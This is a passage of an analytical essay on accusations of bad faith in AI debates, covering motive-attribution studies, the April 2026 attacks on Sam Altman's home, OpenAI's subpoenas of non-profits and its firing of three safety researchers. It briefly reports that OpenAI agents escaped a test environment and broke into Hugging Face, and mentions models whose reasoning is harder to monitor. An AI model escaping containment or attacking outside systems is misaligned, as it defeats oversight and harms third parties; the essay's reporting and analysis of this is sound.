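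The timing is weak evidence of coordination for the same reason. Coxon's thread eventually had 173 million views, and people who disliked its message would have responded whether or not anyone organised them. If 90% of coordinated campaigns and 80% of uncoordinated reactions would produce such a surge, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. Shared employers and funders are better evidence, because unconnected people are less likely to have them, and near-identical wording is better still. In January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) had pointed to suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers who opposed a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. People can copy each other without being paid, but a dozen commentators are unlikely to choose the same phrases about an obscure chip bill by chance.

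AI safety groups organise publicity too, so if organised publicity proved insincerity, both camps would be insincere. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that safety groups were signing up people who make popular videos, and had approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers. ControlAI, a British non-profit, worked with creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

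People who sincerely agree have good reason to organise, so coordination doesn't prove insincerity. When workers at a threatened factory arrive at a hearing with identical printed signs, somebody has coordinated them, but most of them really do want to keep their jobs. Johnston presents a choice between earnest scepticism and a coordinated campaign, but an investor who thinks regulation would ruin the industry could be an earnest sceptic and also take part in a campaign. To show that the investor was acting in bad faith, Johnston would need evidence such as a message in which the investor admitted finding the warnings convincing.

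## Do accusations of bad faith make the conflict worse?

Critch argues that accusations of bad faith destroy possible bargains, because each side comes to expect the worst of the other. Psychologists have tested parts of this argument, and the best-known experiments studied American political parties or Israelis and Palestinians.

### Love for one's own side, hatred on the other

Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked people why groups fight. In the first of five studies, 285 American Democrats and Republicans rated either their own party or the other one. They judged how far empathy, compassion and kindness towards its own members motivated the party in a conflict, and how far dislike, indifference and hatred towards its opponents did. In the next two studies, 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians explained why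 people on each side supported bombing Gaza or firing rockets into Israel. The average ratings were:

| Who answered (scale) | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans (1 to 7) | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis (1 to 4) | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians (1 to 4) | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Every group thought that love motivated its own side more than hate did, and that the reverse was true of its opponents. The Palestinians, however, saw little difference between the two motives on their own side. Waytz and colleagues suggest that weaker groups may find it more normal to express anger.

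These ratings can't show who is mistaken, since people may be too generous to their own side as well as too harsh on the other. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in how people answer, not necessarily an error. Hatred is also sometimes a real motive. *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* reports on games played by football fans and by supporters of political parties. It concludes that hatred can play an important role, depending on how hostile the groups already are and whether the conflict is about morality.

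In the fourth study, another 498 Israelis answered questions about Palestinian motives and about peace. Those who thought Palestinians were motivated more by hatred and less by love were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and less willing to vote for a peace deal (−0.15). Both links are weak. The stronger one accounts for about 5% of the variation in willingness to negotiate. People who had already decided against talks may also have attributed hatred to Palestinians to justify that decision.

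In the fifth study, Waytz and colleagues tried to change what people believed about their opponents. They offered some of 331 Democrats and Republicans a chance at a $12 bonus for judging the other party's motives accurately. Participants who didn't get the offer rated the other party's hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those who did rated hate at 4.35 and love at 4.70, reversing the usual pattern. The offer also made them a little more optimistic about reaching agreements (3.52 against 3.14 on a seven-point scale) and slightly less convinced that their opponents could never change, but it did not make them significantly more willing to negotiate.

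The reversal may be less impressive than it looks, because the researchers told participants that they would compare the answers with what the other party said about itself. Someone who wanted the $12 could have guessed how opponents would describe themselves without believing it. The rise in optimism suggests that some participants did change their minds, but only slightly.

Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the finding. They replicated it with 635 American partisans and then with another 641. In the first sample, the pattern accounted for about 26% of the relevant variation in ratings, compared with 23% in the original American study. The pattern was still present when 500 people from the second sample answered again three months later.

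Hughes and Stewart also asked how much participants felt the other party threatened their own party's resources and values. People who felt more threatened attributed worse motives to the other party, but their ratings of their own party's motives hardly differed from those of people who felt less threatened. Perceived threat explained about 12% of the variation in ratings of the other party in the first study and 9% in the second. The researchers measured perceived threat but didn't try to alter it, so people may have felt threatened because they already thought badly of their opponents.

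### Selfishness, stupidity and violence

In AI debates, people accuse each other of greed and ideology more often than of hatred, so a 2005 series of studies by Glenn Reeder and colleagues is more relevant. *Are people who disagree with you inherently evil?* quotes part of their abstract. Opponents of the Iraq war attributed more selfish motives to those behind it than its supporters did, and the researchers found similar results for abortion and gay marriage. In Overcoming Bias' *None Evil or All Evil?*, Reeder says people find it hard to accept that those who disagree with them "come to their conclusions in good faith".

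Reeder and colleagues found the bias mainly among people highly involved in the issue. That is a bad sign for arguments about AI, where many of the loudest participants have built careers on their positions.

But people can think badly of their opponents without thinking them wicked. Democrats and Republicans in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* rated each other as more unintelligent than immoral. Someone who thinks an opponent is stupid can still presume good faith, since a stupid person can be sincere. People can also suspect bad motives without any rivalry. In the first experiment of *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, 323 people read short fictional stories and expected the characters to act on whichever of their motives was worst.

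If people misjudge their opponents, correcting them might help. Mernyk and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Correcting Inaccurate Metaperceptions Reduces Americans' Support for Partisan Violence*, a set of preregistered studies with 4,741 participants in total. They proposed that Americans support violence against the other party partly because they greatly exaggerate that party's support for violence against them. Telling people the actual level of that support lowered their own support for violence.

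*Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes similar findings from studies in which most Jews and Arabs opposed violence, but each group underestimated the other's opposition. Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel who learned the other group's actual views became more opposed to violence. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) extends a related result to elected politicians.

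Later work suggests that the effects of these corrections are fragile. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that the corrections had no effect when people also received competing information. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* pooled 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and found the evidence for such corrections weak. In its own preregistered experiments, with 2,846 participants, changing people's beliefs about the other party had no consistent effect on their hostility or support for violence. People who hear a correction about AI companies or AI safety advocates will also hear plenty of competing information, so Druckman's result is probably the more realistic guide.

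### How far the results carry over to AI

These experiments support only a modest version of Critch's argument. People tend to think worse of their opponents' motives than the opponents themselves do, and those who think worst of them are somewhat more pessimistic about reaching agreement. When researchers made people less suspicious, they became slightly less pessimistic, but their willingness to negotiate hardly changed. The experiments started from suspicions people already had, and did not test whether a public accusation creates new suspicion or how it affects the person accused.

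The experiments didn't measure judgements of honesty either. In the strict sense, someone who lies to protect a side they love is in bad faith, but someone who openly hates the other side is not. Critch's wider sense of bad faith, being closed to peaceful coexistence, fits the experiments better.

The AI debate differs from party politics and war in some ways that should make suspicion milder. Most Americans who rate the other party have never argued with its leaders, while many AI researchers know their opponents personally and can describe their arguments accurately, as the forecasters did in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. The AI camps are also looser than parties, and people move between them. But some people in the debate think their opponents may get everybody killed, and others think their opponents would deny the world cures for disease. If Hughes and Stewart's finding about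 threat holds here too, both groups will be quick to suspect bad motives. It seems reasonable to expect the same pattern in AI debates, but surveys about Congress or Gaza aren't a good guide to its size.

### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

Arguments about the effects of rhetoric became much more urgent in April 2026. Shortly before 4 a.m. on the 10th, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports a small fire at the top of the driveway gate and no injuries. That morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away.

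In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, struck the building's glass doors with a chair and threatened to kill anyone inside. According to the complaint, he had kerosene, a lighter and a document called "Your Last Warning", which advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors and listed names and addresses. He faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, and state charges that include attempted murder.

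Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and the law presumes him innocent. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported his lawyer as saying that he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that investigators were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout for him and who they thought might have helped him.

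The second incident has a much weaker connection to AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's San Francisco home hit by drive-by shooting* reports that a passenger in a passing car apparently fired a shot at Altman's property at 1:40 a.m. on Sunday 12 April. Surveillance cameras recorded the number plate, and police arrested two people aged 25 and 23. Police booked both for negligent discharge of a firearm, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO's home after last attack* (2026) notes that the police statement mentioned neither Altman nor a possible motive, so counting the shooting as violence against AI is a guess.

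That same month, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre. The councilman found a note reading "No data centers". Residents who oppose these buildings usually complain about electricity bills and noise, so talk of extinction probably doesn't explain the attack. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* found no clear trend of violence related to AI.

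### The dispute over blame

Within days, some supporters of the industry blamed its critics. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, wrote that "doomers" should look seriously at what they had "helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). X users replied that AI executives had often warned of disaster too. Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI without naming a side.

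Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, made the charge most carefully. She told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that violence should surprise nobody when prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent. She argued that young, anxious followers looking for a purpose can become radicals "even without explicit calls for violence". She pointed to a documentary featuring Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but said that Elmore raises "the stakes about doom".

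PauseAI condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had barely been involved. He had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none with an explicit call to violence. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026) reports that a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. Stop AI, a separate group that favours civil disobedience, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When told that it would, he stopped posting there.

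The organisations giving these accounts have an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him, but court records or copies of the messages could expose a false account. If the accounts are accurate, they are evidence against the idea that either group encouraged him. They don't refute Weiss-Blatt's argument, which was about the effect of a message on a vulnerable listener, whether or not that listener belongs to a group.

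A few people on the safety side took that worry seriously. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he warned in an interview in The Philadelphia Inquirer that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and that preventing this takes constant effort. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping violent groups together with those that want regulation or a pause. He also thought that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment, citing the Luddites, who turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

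Altman first suspected that the attack was linked to a critical magazine profile of him. He called the profile "incendiary" but later withdrew the word. No public evidence connects the suspect to the profile. Altman also asked everyone for calmer rhetoric and good-faith debate.

### Alarm, accusation and incitement

People in this dispute often treat alarm, accusation and incitement as one thing. Saying that AI may kill everyone is alarm. Saying that Altman or Amodei knows this and doesn't care is accusation. Calling on people to commit violence is incitement. Krishnan's complaint treated alarm as incitement, although the groups he had in mind had told their members not to use violence.

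Presuming good faith limits what people can accuse their opponents of, but it barely limits how much alarm they can express about AI. Bensinger and colleagues can expect human extinction and still believe that every executive in the industry is sincere. The presumption also isn't the reason incitement is wrong, since calling for someone's murder is just as wrong when that person is a proven liar.

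Presuming good faith doesn't rule out every harsh accusation. Amodei has said publicly that AI could destroy humanity. A critic who says he is knowingly gambling with other people's lives is taking him at his word and accusing him of recklessness, a charge that becomes stronger if the listener believes he is sincere. The presumption does require evidence for claims that he secretly wants people to die or that he invented the danger, because those are allegations of a hidden motive or a lie.

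"A Eulogy for Man", a post on a blog in Moreno-Gama's name, warned that AI would cause extinction, blamed "a few insecure men at the top" for the decision to build it, and praised an archetype called the Warrior, who is willing to kill for his ideas. Investigators said in April that they still had work to do on the blog. If he wrote the post, a norm of presuming good faith would have changed little in it, because it calls the men insecure and reckless but doesn't accuse them of deceit.

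Someone could reason their way from alarm about AI to violence without thinking the target wicked. They would have to believe that AI will soon kill everyone, that hurting an executive would prevent it, that nothing peaceful could, and that the attack would be morally permissible. On that reasoning, an honest executive who builds a deadly machine by mistake is as dangerous as a liar. Accusations of bad faith may still matter, because people find it easier to excuse violence against someone they think evil. But campaigners who want to prevent attacks have better arguments than their opponents' sincerity. An attack on one executive would leave his company's staff, computers and competitors in place, and it would probably discredit everyone asking for regulation.

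If Weiss-Blatt is right, alarm about AI is dangerous even when the people raising it treat Altman as sincere. The only complete remedy would be to say less about extinction. The companies would have to do this too, since Altman and other industry leaders have also said that AI could lead to mass destruction. But this would be a very bad remedy if the warnings were true.

### The fear of sounding hostile

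People who want sharper criticism of AI companies worry that a norm against hostility will silence true warnings. Suppose an engineer learns that a new model escaped from its test environment, and that her managers saw the report and released the model anyway. The public needs to know both facts, but the second sounds like an accusation against her managers, even if she says nothing about their motives. If she fears that colleagues will call her hostile, or that officials will blame her for the next attack, she may leave out the managers or say nothing.

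The presumption of good faith, correctly understood, would let her report everything she saw. But she can't count on her audience to distinguish a report of someone's conduct from an attack on their character. Norms of politeness often work by making people cautious about saying even things the norms clearly allow, which is a real drawback of promoting the presumption in public.

There is a little evidence that the April attack had such an effect. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that some members felt anxious about being too closely associated with the incident. She thought peaceful organising had become more important because it gives people an alternative to violence. PauseAI similarly argued that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful outlet. If they are right, silencing critics could increase the danger of violence.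 But anxiety among a few activists doesn't show that anyone withheld a true warning. Coxon's resignation in September shows that the attack didn't silence everyone, but there is no public record of people who decided to say nothing.

An experiment could help show which kinds of speech do harm. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a factual warning about AI, the same warning with an added claim that a named executive knows the danger and doesn't care, or an unrelated article. They could then ask everyone for their views on violence and on negotiating with AI companies, and how seriously they take the danger. If only the added claim increased support for violence, campaigners could drop it and keep the warning. If the plain warning had the same effect, presuming good faith would be the wrong way to prevent violence.

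Such an experiment would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for violence from 2% to 3%. Even then, it would measure only opinions. Almost everyone who says in a survey that violence is justified will never attack anybody, and one attacker among millions of readers is too rare for any experiment to detect. Evidence from Moreno-Gama's trial about what he read, when he read it and how ill he was could help explain his case, but not other people's.

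To measure silence, researchers could survey staff at AI companies anonymously and at regular intervals, asking how dangerous they think their work is and whether they have held back a specific concern. If public statements became milder after an attack while the anonymous answers stayed the same, fear was probably suppressing warnings. If the anonymous answers became milder too, people may have changed their minds. Asking those who held back what they feared would help to distinguish fear of sounding hostile from fear of losing their jobs, which a more relaxed norm about accusations would not reduce.

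## How critics are treated in practice

Anyone deciding whether to voice a concern about AI can look at what happened to people who already did. Some faced a company's lawyers or lost their jobs, while others met only coolness at a conference or insults on social media. In each case somebody judged whether the critic was acting in good faith, and it matters who judged, what evidence they had and what they could do to the critic.

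### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy handed Nathan Calvin a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, during dinner. Calvin was general counsel at Encode, a non-profit with three staff that was working on SB 53, the California AI safety bill. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI had issued two subpoenas, one to Encode and one to Calvin. Later that month a man came with legal papers to the home of Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that by October at least seven non-profits had said they had received subpoenas.

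OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit from Elon Musk, who wanted to stop it from turning into a for-profit company. Many of the recipients had criticised the same change. Encode had also filed an amicus brief, a submission to the court from someone outside the case, which supported some of Musk's arguments, according to a news report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. The subpoenas asked about links to Musk, but they also asked about much else:

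| Recipient | Some of what OpenAI demanded |
|---|---|
| Encode and Calvin | Any part Musk had in founding or funding Encode; all documents about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI" |
| The Midas Project and Johnston | Every source of funding, with dates and amounts; all documents about OpenAI's governance and structure |
| San Francisco Foundation | Any relationship with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or Meta; everything connected to OpenAI's structure |
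| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Documents about an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, and about a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's conversion |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine. He wrote that Musk was trying to damage the company for his own financial benefit and that Encode had taken Musk's side in court. Kwon said OpenAI had subpoenaed the other groups because they also seemed to oppose the restructuring, so Musk could in theory be backing them. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* adds that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors.

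A non-profit's opposition to OpenAI's restructuring is weak evidence that it took money from Musk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the non-profits that follow OpenAI closely had money from Musk, and that all of these opposed the restructuring, as did 60% of the rest. Then only about 8% of the opponents would have Musk's money, because 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6) is about 0.08.

The suspicion was more reasonable for some recipients than for others. Musk's foundation had been a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena. But the Midas Project had raised less than $75,000 in the previous year, and Johnston told Field that if Musk was paying for it, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it". The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI's representatives at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

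OpenAI could fairly reply that a front group would also deny being one. An answer that carries legal penalties for lying is better evidence than a remark in a meeting. That is a good argument for a short, formal question about Musk and Meta, which Johnston said he would happily have answered, but not for demanding Encode's correspondence about SB 53. Kwon said that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only offered comments to align it with other standards. Calvin said that OpenAI had asked the governor to exempt companies that worked with the federal government on testing AI, which would have removed most of the bill's force. If Calvin was right, OpenAI was demanding the private papers of an opponent in an ongoing political dispute.

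Calvin thought OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext "to intimidate their critics". Johnston speculated that the company wanted to find out whom to buy off, or to bury his group in paperwork while state officials were deciding whether to allow the restructuring. Both were accusing OpenAI of bad faith in the strict sense, which is hiding its real purpose. The breadth of the demands is some evidence for this, but lawyers in large cases often ask for far more than they need, so it is better evidence of overreach than of intent. The innocent explanation would be stronger if Kwon had said that the lawyers went too far instead of defending what they had done.

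Whatever their purpose, the demands burdened the groups that received them. Encode found lawyers who would work for free, which Calvin thinks saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer refused him, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. His group had helped produce *The OpenAI Files*, a critical report that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. Full compliance would have given OpenAI the records of those conversations.

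James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the non-profits' legal fees. The offer would have been a useful signal because it would have cost little for a company that only wanted to know about Musk, but would have defeated the purpose of one that wanted to exhaust its critics.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly questioned the tactics. He wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying "this doesn't seem great", and that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He agreed with Kwon that Musk was out to get OpenAI, so nobody could sensibly dismiss him as a Musk ally. He did not accuse any colleague of lying. In his view, abuses of power result from many small, borderline choices that nobody resists.

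A judge limited part of OpenAI's inquiry without considering whether any critic was sincere. The court had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company, but reconsidered after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that by 29 August 2025 a magistrate judge had blocked, for the time being, further inquiry into the offer and any part Meta played in it. As of October, Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted. In 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to dismiss Musk's lawsuit unanimously, according to TIME's *Musk's Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI's Struggles*. OpenAI therefore won the case it had given as its reason for the subpoenas. But the jury ruled on Musk's claims and did not decide whether he had secretly backed any of the non-profits or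 whether OpenAI had been entitled to their papers.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

About a year after the subpoenas, OpenAI was in a dispute with members of its own safety staff. In July 2026 a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the hack. That autumn it dismissed Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI; Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

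CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote on X that a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but not what the three had done. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator, which seems to imply that their contact with the evaluator was at least part of the complaint.

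The researchers gave their side in a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they leaked a story about a new kind of model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They say the leak hurt their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such models. Each of them also describes a different complaint:

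- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He got no details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X.
- Balesni was arranging commitments between companies to keep AI systems monitorable. He says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any, and says he removed sensitive details from documents and checked with his managers before sharing them.
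- Wang says the complaint against her was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The letter says that Balesni acted "in good faith and within the company's norms". OpenAI's public statement contradicts only the second of these claims. An employee can break a rule about sensitive information through an honest misjudgement, especially if, as Korbak and colleagues say, the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while they worked on it. But OpenAI also called the matter a breach of trust and, by Korbak's account, told him that it no longer trusted him, which suggests the company suspected something worse than a mistake.

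Balesni accused OpenAI more directly. He called the firings "pretextual", meaning that the company gave a false reason to hide the real one. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they could be fired next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

The evidence so far doesn't show who is right. In OpenAI's favour, it had invited METR in, and it did not dismiss the hundreds of staff who had publicly supported slowing down. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees calling for "pacing", Wang's word for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety can catch up. So concern about safety can't by itself have cost people their jobs, but this doesn't rule out the narrower charge that OpenAI punished close contact with outsiders.

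Better evidence probably exists, mostly inside the company. Wang's account is the easiest to check, because her requests to the IT department should have left a record and the executive knows when she reported the message. To check Korbak's and Balesni's accounts, an investigator would need to know the policies in force at the time, what messages they sent, and how OpenAI treated other employees who sent similar ones. If OpenAI had kept colleagues who shared as much with less critical outsiders, that would support Balesni's charge. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing such details, but those wouldn't explain why it gave Korbak no details, if his account is accurate. METR, which knows at least its own side of the correspondence, declined to comment to NPR.

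The dismissals could frighten other staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who knows that three colleagues broke a rule, but not which rule, has to guess what is still safe to say to an auditor, and a cautious employee will say less. Korbak and colleagues say that the remaining staff have become afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying that their dismissal did wider harm, and nobody has published a survey of those staff. They also ask OpenAI to set out clear written rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would be useful whichever side is right.

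### Altman's welcome to good-faith critics

A few months before the dismissals, on the day of the April 2026 attack on his home, Altman wrote that he welcomed "good-faith criticism and debate". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* compares that phrase with his company's conduct.

A leader who uses the phrase may be inviting criticism, meaning that honest opponents will get an answer and need not fear reprisals. The phrase can also set a condition for being heard, in which case the person being criticized decides who meets it. Altman might more easily see good faith in someone who wants OpenAI to publish better safety reports than in someone who wants the company closed, though both could be equally honest.

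Altman's post gave some reason for concern. In it, he called a critical *New Yorker* profile of him "incendiary", though he later withdrew the word. The NonZero Newsletter describes the profile as full of anonymous testimony to Altman's duplicity. A journalist who accurately reports what her sources told her is acting in good faith, even if the report hurts its subject. But Altman was writing within hours of a firebombing, so it would be unfair to treat his choice of word as a settled policy.

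OpenAI's conduct is better evidence, and it supports both readings. The San Francisco Foundation says that OpenAI's representatives didn't answer its questions about the restructuring, and that it later received a subpoena. But OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research read internal records about an embarrassing failure, and their report revealed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees, though the company still chooses which critics to invite.

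In October an OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations of the three people it had just dismissed. They had recommended keeping outside auditors, preserving the ability to monitor advanced models and supporting open discussion of safety. The research leader separated the value of the proposals from the character of the people who made them, much as Davis recommends. But OpenAI had already promised to keep outside auditors, so agreeing to that recommendation committed the company to nothing new. Whether it keeps the promise will be better evidence of how it treats criticism than the agreement is.

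Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works for Anthropic, found Altman's call for calm unconvincing because OpenAI had fought regulation. The company had lobbied against SB 1047 and for a weaker AI Act in the European Union, and had backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm caused with its models. But opposing a bill doesn't show that a company refuses to listen to critics, and the columnist granted that such lobbying is partly just democracy. A rule that excluded alarming critics would also have excluded Altman, who, as the columnist pointed out, wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

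The same column gives an example of someone presuming good faith while firmly criticizing an opponent. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, had told staff that Anthropic built its story on fear, restriction and the idea that a small elite should control AI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know her and so assumed she was genuine. But he said her description was wrong and that OpenAI's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic, because the caricatures encouraged tribalism when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety.

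### Sceptics among AI safety advocates

Sceptics who attend AI safety events report much milder treatment. Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, doubts that artificial general intelligence is coming. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), he compares a conference on its dangers to a service in someone else's church. He met many friendly people there and doesn't say that anyone accused him of lying or of working for the industry. But the believers made him feel that his doubts came from a limited imagination, ignorance of the newest systems or even a lack of empathy.

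All of these explain a sceptic's view by something the sceptic lacks. This is a polite form of what C. S. Lewis called Bulverism, and it can happen even when everyone presumes good faith, because a person can be both sincere and unimaginative. Presuming good faith means accepting that Salvaggio is honest, but it doesn't oblige anyone to take his reasons seriously, which requires charity.

Salvaggio also describes a ritual in private policy discussions, in which people who raise a doubt first apologise for sounding like sceptics and insist they are not. This seems to gain them credibility. Anyone who asks the group to acknowledge that superintelligence is implausible may hear that this is unhelpful, or that they are bringing politics into a technical discussion. He would like to talk about the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design advanced faster than its safety and whose failings led companies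 to change how they built cars. The comparison would raise the question of what AI companies owe the public when they design their products, and he thinks people at these conferences avoid it as too political.

This is one man's experience, and he doesn't name the conference or anyone who spoke to him, so the other people present can't give their version. He also explains his opponents' beliefs much as they explain his, tracing the appeal of their warnings to decades of science fiction. But he writes that the AI risk community "is not full of cynics and frauds", and calls its members well-meaning.

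Some of his technical claims have not held up well. In October 2025 he called AI "hopelessly stupid" and argued that many apparent improvements were tricks of presentation, but within a year AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics. His listeners may have been right to reject part of what he said. But his points about biased systems and corporate power don't depend on how capable AI is, and a group that stopped listening at his first mistake would have missed them.

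Some older writing treated scepticism as a problem to manage. In 2018 Seth Baum, who had warned that companies might exploit doubts about superintelligence, surveyed ways to prevent and correct misinformation about it, drawing heavily on research into misinformation about global warming. Misinformation in this sense means a false claim, which a person can make in good faith. But climate scientists could check the claims they rejected against decades of measurements, while nobody in 2018 could measure a superintelligence. The comparison also associates honest sceptics with oil companies that knew their claims were false.

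Sceptics have received a fairer hearing where organisers gave them the same standing as everyone else. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited equal numbers of sceptical and worried participants and had them summarise each other's views. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the joint essay with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, so neither camp could dismiss the other's objections as unhelpful. Salvaggio, by contrast, was a guest at an event that others had planned around a premise he rejects. Equal standing didn't produce agreement in the first two cases, but it left a written record of what each side thought and why.

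### Mechanize and Holly Elmore

Effective altruists have had similar quarrels among themselves. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, which aims to speed up the automation of work. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch, which researches trends in AI, and Barnett had worked there. AI safety funders had supported Epoch. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, called Barnett a "sellout and traitor" on X.

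Barnett replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that he still considered himself an effective altruist because he wanted to use evidence to improve the world. He thought that slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value for much of the community, and that the reaction to his company resembled cult behaviour.

One commenter replied that Elmore's complaint was that Barnett had taken money meant for AI safety and was now allegedly using the results to speed AI up, not that he had founded a company. This is a much better accusation than "traitor", because evidence could confirm or refute it. Barnett denied it, saying that no donor's money had gone into Mechanize and that the founders did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of data or tools from their earlier jobs. The commenter corrected part of the charge after someone pointed out that the funders had wanted to understand AI's progress, not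 necessarily to slow it.

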